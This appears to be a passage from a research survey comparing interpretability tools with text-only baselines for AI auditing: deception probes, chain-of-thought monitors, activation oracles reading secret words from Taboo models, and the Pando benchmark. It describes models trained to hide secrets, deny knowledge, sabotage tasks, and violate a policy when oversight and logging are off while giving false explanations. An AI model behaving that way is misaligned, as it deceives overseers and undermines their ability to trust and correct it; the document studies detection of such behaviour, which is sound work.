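| Explain, new topics | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The probes lost much of their performance but still outperformed the question-only classifier on every dataset. Their lead grew on ParaRel and HotpotQA, hardly changed on Mintaka, and fell by more than half on Explain, which asks for long answers. This is better evidence for the probes than the harmful-request experiments provided, because the advantage usually survived when the obvious cues were gone.

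Seo and colleagues subtract the small encoder's score from the probe's and treat the difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This may overstate that awareness, because a reader with more knowledge than the small encoder could tell that a question concerns an obscure person and expect most models to get it wrong. Some of the probe's lead may come from such information about the question rather than from information about Llama. The subtraction could also understate what the activations add, which is the problem conditional probing was meant to solve.

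A simple signal from the model's output also did well. Seo and colleagues instructed Llama to answer in one word and used only the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. After the changes, this signal scored 0.73 on ParaRel, 0.74 on HotpotQA and 0.76 on Mintaka, slightly higher than the probe on all three, though it did worse on Explain. An outsider can use it without seeing activations if the model's provider reveals token probabilities.

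### The length of the answer

Other detectors look for errors after the model has answered, when the text includes the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares several of them with answer length on three sets of questions. These detectors are not trained probes. EigenScore, for example, has the model answer a question several times and measures how much the internal representations of the answers vary.

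EigenScore correlated strongly with answer length, at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.747, compared with 0.751 for the variation in length between answers. On Mistral it was 0.694, compared with 0.713 for the average length of the answers. Semantic entropy, which also compares several answers to a question, beat every measure of length on both models by about 2 points.

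The labels in earlier work had made the problem worse. Researchers often counted an answer as wrong if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was too low. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed this test whether or not they were true, so a detector could succeed by recognising long answers. On one dataset, EigenScore reached 0.873 for Mistral with the ROUGE labels but only 0.669 when a language model labelled the answers instead.

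How well an answer's length predicts false statements depends on the question. *HalluCXR* (2026) studies false statements by models that interpret chest X-rays. Length alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and two facts about the query raised this only to 0.858. But for narrow questions, whose answers are all short, length scored 0.449, slightly worse than guessing.

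In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a critic that uses the model's internals had a higher AUROC than an external judge in each of four bands of output length. The gap was largest for the shortest outputs (0.966 against 0.894) and much smaller in the third band (0.980 against 0.968). Length therefore does not explain the critic's advantage, though topic or wording still might.

### Deception and black-to-white boosts

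*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known results for deception. The probe was trained on simple factual statements that a model made under instructions to be either honest or dishonest. It separated honest from deceptive responses in several scenarios that were more realistic, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it flagged 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The second result is less informative about deception, because ordinary chat also differs from the scenarios in topic. A probe that responded to the topic would flag honest responses in the same scenarios too.

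A monitor may be able to detect a lie from the transcript alone. For example, if a model trades on a confidential tip and later denies having had one, a monitor that reads both passages can see the contradiction. So even a high AUROC does not show how much a probe would add to a monitor that already reads the full transcript.

Parrack and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring this addition as the "black-to-white performance boost", the performance of a monitor given both the transcript and the probe's output minus that of a monitor given only the transcript. If the first has an AUROC of 0.93 and the second 0.90, the boost is 0.03, even if the probe alone scores 0.96 on another test. The design resembles conditional probing because both monitors receive the baseline, which here is the transcript. According to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), Parrack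 and colleagues tried several ways of combining probe and monitor, and found that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions have significant limitations, including a reliance on spurious correlations.

As with any input-only baseline, a weak text monitor makes the boost look larger, and the probe may be reading an internal state even if the boost is zero.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of agents that sabotage their tasks, compares probes with several language models that read an episode and give each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. For the largest agents, one of these monitors is the agent itself. This monitor is especially relevant because, like the text-only version of Bauer and colleagues' oracle, it could in principle compute the target's activations itself. If a probe beats it, the likely reason is that its scores don't reflect information it could have computed.

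### Nine tasks where reading the reasoning fails

In the comparisons so far, reading the text was often enough. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues instead assembled nine tasks on which reading the text works badly. The text here is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Most of the tasks use Qwen3-32B. They include predicting whether the model is about to stop reasoning, whether it agreed with a user only out of deference, and how undecided it still is between several answers. In another task, Gemma 3 27B is repeatedly told that its answer is wrong, and the goal is to predict whether it will use a command that it believes will delete it.

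The labels come from repeated sampling. For the first task, Ivanova and colleagues continued each piece of reasoning 50 times and kept it only if at least 45 continuations agreed on whether the reasoning would soon end. They also balanced the test sets for the question being answered and for length, because reasoning that is about to end tends to be longer.

The comparison covered three kinds of probes and two kinds of text reader. One reader was TF-IDF, a classifier that counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. The other was GPT-5.2, given a description of the task and, in some versions, a few labelled examples. For most tasks, the score is the share of positive cases recognised multiplied by the share of negative cases recognised. A coin flip therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a monitor that always answers "yes" scores 0.

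Each method was tested on data that resembled its training data (in-distribution) and on data that did not (out-of-distribution). Either probes or TF-IDF beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. TF-IDF uses only text, so this result doesn't show that internals beat text on all six.

The probes had their largest advantage in predicting whether the reasoning was about to end. After training on other kinds of questions, every probe reached an AUROC above 0.90 on mathematical puzzles, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. But TF-IDF also beat GPT-5.2 by a wide margin, so the words contained much of the signal. GPT-5.2 had a strong bias towards answering "yes". In some versions it predicted that the reasoning was about to end for every item, although this was true of only half. Ivanova and colleagues could not remove the bias with better prompts, and they do not claim that the task is impossible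 for all text monitors.

On self-deletion, linear probes and probes on sparse autoencoder latents scored well above every text method, again after training on other kinds of questions. However, when GPT-5.2 gave a confidence score, it ranked the conversations about as well as the probes did, with a similar AUROC. It scored lower because its cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

A task about hints provides the clearest case of a probe still working after a real change of data. Qwen received multiple-choice questions along with a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and the detector had to determine whether Qwen had relied on the note. In an early version, some hints were wrong, and text monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often by checking only whether Qwen had answered correctly. Ivanova and colleagues therefore made every hint correct.

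| Method | In-distribution | Everyday physical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| TF-IDF | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The attention probe, which reads activations from the whole chain of thought, did worse than both text methods on familiar data but did better on unfamiliar data. However, the unfamiliar set has only 20 questions, with many samples of each.

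On other tasks, the probes' advantage disappeared. When estimating how undecided Qwen was, the attention probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar questions, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2 and 15% for TF-IDF. On new datasets, all three did worse than always guessing the average. In detecting deference to users, a linear probe scored 0.81 in-distribution and GPT-5.2 with examples scored 0.83, but both fell to about chance when the task changed from moral dilemmas to sarcasm. TF-IDF declined least. A detector given only how undecided Qwen was had an AUROC of 0.83, so the task partly measures uncertainty. GPT-5.2 did better than most probes at judging whether a chain of thought was unusually long for its question, perhaps because it can estimate a normal length.

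The training was also unequal, since the probes and TF-IDF had 46,160 examples for the first task and GPT-5.2 had a handful at most. The fairest comparison for a probe would be a language model trained on the text of the same examples. Without that comparison, a probe's advantage over GPT-5.2 may come more from its training than from the activations.

A later version of the work, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, adds human reviewers, monitors with optimised prompts and a language-model agent with interpretability tools. The human reviewers and the monitors often did no better than chance. No method was best on every task. A combination of all the methods, chosen by their in-distribution results, beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks under the shifted conditions. The human results do not show that the answer is missing from the text, since TF-IDF found a signal in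 some of the same texts and people may not know which words to look for.

### What a cheap probe is worth

A developer who wants to catch sabotage may find a probe useful even if it hasn't found an internal state, because it needs far less computation than a separate text monitor. The target model has already computed the activations that the probe reads. A linear probe on one activation of Llama-3-8B multiplies 4,096 numbers by 4,096 weights and adds the results. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token it reads, about two million times as many. In one of the two settings in *Telling FIBS*, the separate text monitors scored only every fourth step and the last one to save money, while the probes covered every step. Some commercial monitors also refused to score certain steps.

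A probe that performs as well as a language-model monitor can therefore be the better choice, or serve as a first filter to select episodes for the monitor, which needs more compute. This argument does not apply to a probe that only matches naive Bayes, because counting words also takes little compute, or to a probe whose accuracy collapses on new data, as it did for harmful requests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider their probe promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

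A probe's low cost is not evidence that a model knows it is being tested or intends to deceive, and neither is high accuracy if a reader of the same text is equally accurate. Better-matched datasets can remove the cues researchers have thought of, but natural text may always contain others. Seo and colleagues found that their small encoder still did better than chance after they had removed the known cues.

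## Planting knowledge that the input does not contain

Researchers can test a method by training only the target model on an invented fact, such as Tavel Rinn's favourite food, instead of removing cues from natural text one at a time. They then run the target on text that does not state the fact and ask a verbalizer for it, so a correct reply has to come from the activations or a lucky guess. They still have to check that the answer is hard to guess and that the target learned the fact, since otherwise there is nothing to recover.

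### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, PersonaQA, about 72 fictional people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models used these attributes to write 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, about 36,000 texts in all. Li and colleagues trained the target on these texts and then ran it on the sentence "My name is" followed by the person's name. The sentence states none of the attributes, and its wording was new to the target. The verbalizer had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for".

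The dataset has three versions, and each has its own target model. The table shows one person from each version.

| Version | Name | Country | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket | Scrabble |
| Shuffled attributes | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing | Ticket to Ride |
| Invented names and attributes | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball | Lexical Read |

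The scores below are for Llama.

| Version | Country: LIT | Country: Patchscopes | Country: text only | Board game: LIT | Board game: Patchscopes | Board game: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With fitting attributes, LIT named the right country twice as often as the text-only model. Shuffling the attributes removes the connection between a name and a country, and LIT's accuracy then fell to 0.03, so its earlier success must have come almost entirely from inferring countries from names. Beating this input-only baseline therefore did not show that LIT had read what the target learned about each person. Li and colleagues attribute LIT's lead to its shorter answers, which fit within the 20-token limit.

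They also scored LIT's answers about the shuffled target against the original, unshuffled attributes, and its accuracy on country was 0.94. In the biographies the target had learned from, Mohammad Aziz came from France, but LIT usually gave the country his name suggests. It had evidently recovered the name from the activations and relied on its own associations for the rest. It is unclear why this score is higher than the 0.72 for the target that had learned the fitting attributes.

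Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled version, with 0.27 on board games and 0.24 on sports, but it has 32 attempts at each question, and there are few popular sports and games. When Li and colleagues asked a model without activations the same question 32 times and counted any correct answer, it scored 0.19 on both. They suspect that long-winded answers account for the remaining gap. Patchscopes also matched the shuffled answers about as often when it read the target that had learned the fitting attributes, 0.27 of the time on board games and 0.22 on sports, so its score hardly depended on which facts the target had learned.

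Inventing the names and attributes rules out guessing a popular answer. Every method then scored zero on all six attributes. Patchscopes had one apparent success with Ministral, but the answer had only matched part of a longer word in the output. The target model had learned the facts, because when Li and colleagues gave it openings such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it completed them with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, while a model without the training scored zero.

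These zeros are weaker evidence against the verbalizers than they seem. To succeed, a verbalizer has to write "Zephyrball", a word it has never seen, so it might detect that the activations contain something about a sport and still be unable to name it. The shuffled version is fairer on this point because all its answers are ordinary words. In both versions, the activations may not contain the answer at all, because a model that reads "My name is Gravos Brixuna" has no particular reason to retrieve the person's favourite sport.

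### A verbalizer that knows the possible answers

Li and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a larger dataset of 200 invented people, with at most ten different answers for each attribute. They trained the target on all 200 people and the verbalizer on 160 of them, then tested on the other 40. The verbalizer had therefore seen words like "Zephyrball" but had no information about the people in the test. They also trained a linear probe on the target's activations for the 160 people, to check whether the activations contained the facts at all.

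In a second experiment, they kept the trained verbalizer but replaced the target with an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on any of the invented people. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge should fail here.

| Attribute | LIT, trained target | LIT, untrained target | Patchscopes, trained target | Patchscopes, untrained target | Probe, trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
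| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues interpret the trained-target scores as a sign that verbalizers work when they share the target's knowledge, and the untrained-target scores as a sign that verbalizers report knowledge the target lacks. But with so few possible answers, guessing could explain much of both sets of scores. With ten equally common answers, 32 independent guesses would include the right one about 97% of the time. Patchscopes' attempts are far from independent, but naming between two and five different answers at random would be enough to reach its actual scores.

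LIT has one attempt, so its average of 0.24 is above the 0.10 expected from random guessing, but an uneven distribution of answers could explain the difference. If a quarter of the people liked the same drink, for example, always naming that drink would score 0.25. Comparing the two targets is more informative because both involve the same possible answers. LIT did slightly better on average with the target that lacked the knowledge, so its score is no evidence that it read the knowledge from the other target. This comparison is also imperfect, since the second experiment may have included people the verbalizer had learned about.

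The probe does not settle whether the activations contained the facts. It averaged 0.25, about the same as LIT, and was trained on only 160 people. For countries, there was little to find, because the target could recall only 20% of them when prompted, compared with 78–97% for the other attributes. Li and colleagues have therefore shown that their verbalizers do not report the planted facts, but not that a better method would also fail to extract them from the same activations.

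### Activation oracles and secret words

Karvonen and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion. They report that activation oracles can recover information that fine-tuning has added to a model and that the input does not contain, including biographical facts. Their oracles learn from about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about an assistant's instructions. The activations come from a conversation in which the assistant has to behave in a certain way, for instance like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe its tone or behaviour.
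- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Missing words. The oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

A good reader of the text could do most of this without activations, and supplying the preceding words is text inversion. All the training activations came from the original model, so the oracles had no practice at finding planted knowledge. Any success at it shows that they can generalise well beyond their training.

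The main tests use models that Cywiński and colleagues trained in 2025 to keep three kinds of secrets. Besides the 20 Taboo models and the model with encoded instructions, they include models that treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and deny knowing the user's gender. Karvonen and colleagues ran each model on prompts that were meant to extract its secret but got harmless replies. They gave the oracle the activations from the whole prompt and asked it one direct question. For each task, they wrote two versions of this question and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts.

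On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, which was based on the logit lens. On the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best white-box method scored 52%. On gender, the oracle also beat the best white-box method, which used sparse autoencoders. The best black-box method on all three tasks used the opening "The secret is". The oracle at least matched this method on Taboo and gender, but Anthropic, which had several researchers involved in the work, notes that black-box prompting did better on the encoded instructions.

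The Taboo result is good evidence that the oracle used more than the text, since an oracle with no information about the secret word could be right for at most one of the 20 models. But the oracle failed about four times out of five. It also seems to do badly on biographical facts. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) chose the Taboo task for their later study, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, partly because the oracle gives few correct answers on PersonaQA.

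### Why the two sets of results differ

The most obvious difference between the oracles and LIT is training data, since LIT learned only from questions about an assistant's instructions. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on each mixture of tasks and found that the full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. But oracles trained only on LIT's kind of data also had some success at the secret-keeping tasks. More varied training helps, but the lack of it probably does not explain why LIT failed completely on the invented facts.

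The planted facts differ more. A Taboo model has one secret, which was the subject of every game it played in training. When a prompt asks for the word, the model needs to have it available to give a hint or avoid saying it. A PersonaQA target has 432 facts, six for each of 72 people, and the sentence it is given requires none of them. The question may also matter, because the name Mohammad Aziz suggests a specific wrong answer to a question about his country, while a Taboo prompt does not suggest any other noun as the secret.

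The choice of layer could account for some of the difference. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers, while Karvonen and colleagues used a layer halfway through the target. Torrielli and colleagues tested every layer of four Taboo targets and found that the readable region varies a lot. In Gemma-2-9B it lies between about a quarter and half of the way through. In Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, the oracle was at chance before layer 28 and did well only from about layer 37 to layer 58. Averaging over early layers could therefore miss a success in later ones. However, LIT's average on the invented facts was zero, so it can have had little success at any of the first 15 layers.

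Scoring and the number of activations explain less, because the 20-token limit hardly affects LIT's short answers and LIT, like the oracles, received the activations of every token. Since the experiments differ in all these ways at once, they do not show which difference matters most. The most likely explanation is that a single secret the target is using is much easier to read than one of hundreds of facts it does not need at that moment.

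### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Success on models with a single planted fact may not carry over to ordinary models if the planted fact is unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues raised this objection in 2025, when they found that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. A model fine-tuned only on conversations about gold may have activations that are shifted slightly towards gold on every input, even a request for a cake recipe. A verbalizer could name the planted fact by detecting this constant shift, which would still be information about the target that the input lacks. But an ordinary model learns a fact along with millions of others and does not carry a trace of it on every input, so the same verbalizer might find nothing.

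Minder and colleagues looked for such traces by running the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and subtracting one model's activation from the other's at the same token. This removes much of what the activations share, including the content of the prompt. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, then used a natural language autoencoder to describe the difference. Their prompts were unrelated to Taboo and included requests for a story about an Icelandic lighthouse and a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

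For most Taboo models, the descriptions included the secret word, most reliably at tokens before the user's message, such as the chat's formatting tokens and the words "You are a helpful assistant." The activations at these tokens don't depend on what the user writes, so the secret was readable there whether or not the user's message concerned it, as one would expect if fine-tuning had left a constant trace. But fine-tuning also moved the activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the secret as on neutral ones, so the trace is not the only change.

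A common remedy is to mix ordinary conversations into the narrow training data. In the Taboo and gender models that Karvonen and colleagues used, 90% of the fine-tuning data was general chat, and the oracles still recovered some of the secrets. For another test, they trained six models to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and general chat made up half of the data. The oracle received differences between activations and roughly matched earlier white-box methods at identifying the subject of the bad advice.

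In a similar test by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, a black-box agent allowed up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models scored 1.80 out of 5 on average. Three methods that read the differences between the models' internals scored between 2.67 and 3.55. So internals can be useful when an auditor is limited to a few prompts. But a single theme runs through all of these models' fine-tuning, so a constant trace could be enough to identify the theme, even if dilution weakens the trace.

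PersonaQA is much less open to this objection. The target model has learned different facts about each fictional person, so a constant shift might reveal that it has learned about fictional people, but not which of them likes cricket. To answer correctly, a verbalizer has to find something specific to the person in the sentence. This is closer to reading an ordinary model's knowledge, and verbalizers have done badly on this kind of test so far.

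### Counting the same word for other models

A verbalizer may also name a secret word because it tends to mention that word for any model. To check for this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often the descriptions of each Taboo model contained each of the 20 secret words. For most models, the secret word appeared considerably more often than it did for the other models. The main exception was "book". With Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of four sampled descriptions mentioned "book" in 40% of the cases where the secret was another word. A 40% rate for the model whose secret is "book" would therefore be no evidence that the autoencoder had found the secret. "Song" was also common for models with other secrets.

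The same count can show whether extra training has taught a verbalizer to read better or merely to mention more nouns. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained their autoencoder further on six of the Taboo models, rewarding it for naming the secret word, and then tested it on seven others. With Qwen2.5-7B, it named the right word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%, while mentions of the wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. This looks like a real improvement in reading, although the autoencoder also began to mention "snow" for several models with other secrets, in up to 12.6% of descriptions. With Gemma-3-12B, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

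When Blasi Núñez and colleagues reduced the reward for the secret word, the autoencoder started to use words about the game, such as "hint" and "secret word", in nearly all its descriptions. They take this to mean that it was describing the game regardless of the input. Comparing one Taboo model with another would not expose the problem, because they all play the game and the description is true of each. A control for this would need a model that has no secret.

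### Choosing from a list of answers

The opposite error is also possible, since a verbalizer may have information about the answer that it does not write down. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with four activation oracles and 20 secret words. The target processed a short prompt such as "Hint me", and the oracle received the activations of its last ten tokens. In the free-text version, the oracle wrote an answer to a question about the secret word. In the other version, the experimenters calculated the probability that the oracle assigned to each of the 20 words as an answer and chose the most probable. Each version had 6,000 trials per oracle.

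| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Guessing accounts for very little of this. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 targets, so its answer could be right for only one of them, or 5%. Torrielli and colleagues derive this limit by argument, without running a no-activation ablation. Always answering "book" would give a perfect score on the one model whose secret is "book", but an average of only 5%. The limit applies only when a method gives a single answer. Four descriptions of several sentences each can mention many different words, so the only way to tell how many matches are due to chance is to count how often the secret word also appears in descriptions of the wrong models.

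Nearly all the wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, and often copied a word from the question. Some errors copied a word from the target's prompt, as text inversion would. When the free-text answer named none of the 20 words, the oracles still chose the right word from a list 32–48% of the time. When 20 sampled answers named none of the words, they chose the right one from the list 23–30% of the time. The activations had therefore made the right word more probable, but not as probable as generic words such as "secret".

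Free-text scores can thus underestimate what a verbalizer gets from the activations, and Li and colleagues' scores of zero on the invented facts may be an example. One could test this on the invented sports by checking whether LIT assigns "Zephyrball" a higher probability for Gravos Brixuna than for other people. If it did, its failure would be at least partly a failure to produce the word.

An auditor can list the candidate secrets only when they already know roughly what the secret might be, which is seldom true of a real hidden objective. A list also makes the task easier for an auditor with only black-box access, who could probably pick the right one of the 20 words most of the time after a few hints from the Taboo model.

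## When questioning the model is enough: controlled self-explanations

Even if the input does not reveal a planted fact, an auditor may learn it by questioning the target model, as with the Taboo models' secret words. The model's behaviour may also reveal the fact, since a model trained to flatter every user will flatter an auditor too. Zhong and colleagues warn about this elicitation confounder. When an auditor with an interpretability tool finds the fact, the auditor may have learned it from the model's internals or from its replies.

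Comparing this auditor with one who has no tool helps to separate the two explanations, provided both can ask the model the same number of questions. The result also depends on how honestly the model describes itself. Zhong and colleagues controlled both factors in Pando, a benchmark of 720 fine-tuned models.

### Planting a decision rule

Each Pando model is a copy of the small model Gemma-2-2B that answers "yes" or "no" to cases described by ten named fields. In one scenario, it decides whether to buy a car, given fields such as brand, colour, price and horsepower. The other scenarios are about choosing a film and violating a safety policy. Five fields are numbers, and the other five have two possible values each.

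The rule behind the answers is a randomly drawn decision tree, which checks one field at a time until it reaches a "yes" or "no". The tree's depth, from one to four, is the number of fields it checks before reaching an answer. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation, each on 100,000 examples, and kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new cases. Because the trees are random, knowing about cars does not help anyone predict which cars a model will buy.

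A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to add a short, correct explanation of their rule. The rest learned to explain their answers with a different tree, which had the same depth but used none of the same fields.

For the test, a model answers 100 new cases, and an agent sees ten of them, chosen at random, with the model's answers. The agent uses GPT-5.1 to infer a rule from those ten cases and GPT-4.1 to apply the rule to predict the answers to the other 90. The score is the share of those 90 predictions that match the model's answers. An agent with an interpretability tool also receives the tool's output for the same ten cases. To question the model instead, the experimenters start its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because", to match the answer it gave, and pass the next ten tokens it generates to the agent.

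### One rule and two explanations

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with a depth-three tree from the safety-policy scenario. The model receives the case below and answers "yes", meaning it will violate the policy.

| Field | Value | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Low | True rule |
| Logging | Off | True rule |
| Estimated risk | 90/100 | True rule |
| User authorisation | Unauthorised | False explanation |
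| Request complexity | 85/100 | False explanation |
| User trust score | 22/100 | False explanation |
| Tool access | Enabled | Neither |
| Phase | Deployment | Neither |
| Conversation turns | 12 | Neither |
| Minutes since last request | 5 | Neither |

A model trained to explain itself faithfully would output that it answered "yes" because oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70, whereas one trained to mislead would output that the user is unauthorised, the complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50.

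Everything in the false explanation is true of this case, so the auditor cannot detect the error without seeing other cases. If the user were authorised and trusted but the oversight, logging and risk stayed the same, the model would still answer "yes", which would contradict the explanation. A random sample of ten cases might not include such a case.

### Accuracy with and without the tools

Zhong and colleagues compared questioning the model with several tools. Gradient attribution, applied here to words instead of pixels, adds up the values for the words in each field. Relevance patching also works backwards from the answer to the input words, but uses modified calculation rules. Circuit tracing produces a graph of the features that connect the input words to the answer. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all scenarios and depths, with margins of error of about 2 points.

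| What the agent received besides the ten answers | No explanation trained | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
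| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Questioning the model worked at least as well as any tool when the explanations were faithful. When they were false, questioning the model was slightly worse than having only the ten answers, and the agent named fields from the false rule more often than expected by chance (21.8% against 15.2%). Without faithful explanations, the two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points, and relevance patching helped most. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve it.

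Questioning helped so much in the faithful condition because of how the models were trained, as the design intended. An auditor could do as well there by questioning the models as by using relevance patching. Without that comparison, a benchmark that contained only such models could make relevance patching look impressive, since it beat the ten answers alone by 6.4 points.

No agent in this comparison received both a tool and a faithful explanation, so the experiment does not show whether tools add anything to such an explanation. Proposition 2.1 concerns that combination and limits how much a tool can add to a transcript and an explanation. An agent with both might use relevance patching to identify the fields and the model's explanation to find the thresholds, and do better than with either alone.

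The value of the tools also depended on how many answers the agent had. With three answers, relevance patching led by about 10 points when the explanation was missing or false. This lead shrank as the number of answers rose to 50.

Deeper trees made the task harder for every agent. Without explanations, all the agents in the table scored above 92% at depth one, but only 57–61% at depth four. A tree of depth four has 16 possible endpoints, so ten cases leave at least six unseen, and knowing which fields matter does not reveal the answers at those endpoints. Zhong and colleagues therefore also scored how well each agent's rule named the right fields, using F1, which penalises both missing and wrong fields. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4% on this measure, compared with 61.6% for the ten answers alone, so it had found more of the rule than its lead in accuracy suggests.

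### What more could come from the answers

A stronger black-box baseline reduces the tools' apparent advantage. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers and predicts new cases by a majority vote of the rest. The program uses neither the model's internals nor its explanations. Its accuracy was 77.1% without explanations, 76.3% with faithful ones and 78.5% with false ones. In every condition, it beat GPT-5.1 given the same ten answers and roughly equalled gradient attribution. With false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching.

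The program has an advantage because it assumes the rule is a decision tree, which GPT-5.1 had to work out. Even so, its success shows that the ten answers contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted, so some of the tools' lead may reflect a weak baseline. Relevance patching still seems to add something, since it identified the rule's fields better than the program in every condition, by 10.4 points without explanations and 4.9 with false ones. Giving the program the relevance scores as well would test this directly.

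An auditor who could ask enough questions would need no tool. Zhong and colleagues established which fields a model uses by changing each field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and checking how often the model's answer changed. This requires only black-box access. Gradient-based methods estimate something similar from the ten original cases, with one backward pass per case. An auditor who tested every field separately in all ten cases would need at least 100 more questions, and probably more for the numerical fields, where a small change may not cross the threshold. Knowing which fields the model uses is therefore privileged information only when the number of questions is limited.

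The auditing agent in Pando could not choose its questions either. It had only ten random cases, whereas a person who suspected that logging mattered would switch it on and ask again. Zhong and colleagues suggest, as a next step, letting the agent choose its cases. This might help the black-box agent most, because it could use its questions to check which fields matter.

### Signals about the decision and signals about the field

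To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the score each tool gave each field. Suppose a tool gives "brand" a high score in every model because "BMW" is a distinctive word. The score then shows only that the input mentions a brand, which anyone can see. If "brand" gets a high score only in models whose rule uses the brand, the score is evidence about the rule.

They separated these signals with a variance decomposition, using 80 car-buying models and the five fields with two possible values. They first measured how much of the variation in a tool's scores the field's name alone explained. They then added the field's value, such as BMW or Toyota, and finally whether the field was part of the model's rule. The table shows how much each step explained.

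| Tool | Name of the field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being read, regardless of what the model did with it. Relevance patching scores depended mostly on whether the field affected the decision, and for all ten fields they separated models that used the field from models that didn't, with an average AUROC of 0.90. Autoencoder scores were at chance.

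One model says "yes" to used cars, so only the car's condition matters. For a used BMW, relevance patching gave the condition the highest score, 7.85, but gave the price 6.82. Averaging over ten cases helps to remove such near-ties. The logit lens showed mainly that the model was about to say "yes", which the agent already had from the transcript. The most distinctive autoencoder features included one for the BMW brand and another for the condition of things. Both could be active simply because the description mentions a used BMW.

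This analysis may underestimate the autoencoders. It credits a feature to a field only if the feature's description mentions that field, so it misses features that track the decision but are described differently. The autoencoders also came from earlier work on Gemma and were not trained on the models with planted rules. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, to keep the models closer to the original Gemma, did not noticeably help.

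Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent, Claude Code, try to improve the pipeline. It tested 78 versions over about 25 hours, for around $600. The best raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points over relevance patching. Several of the improvements made better use of information the agent already had, for example by listing simple rules that fitted the ten answers. Claude Code also tried autoencoder features, attention weights and new probes, but none helped.

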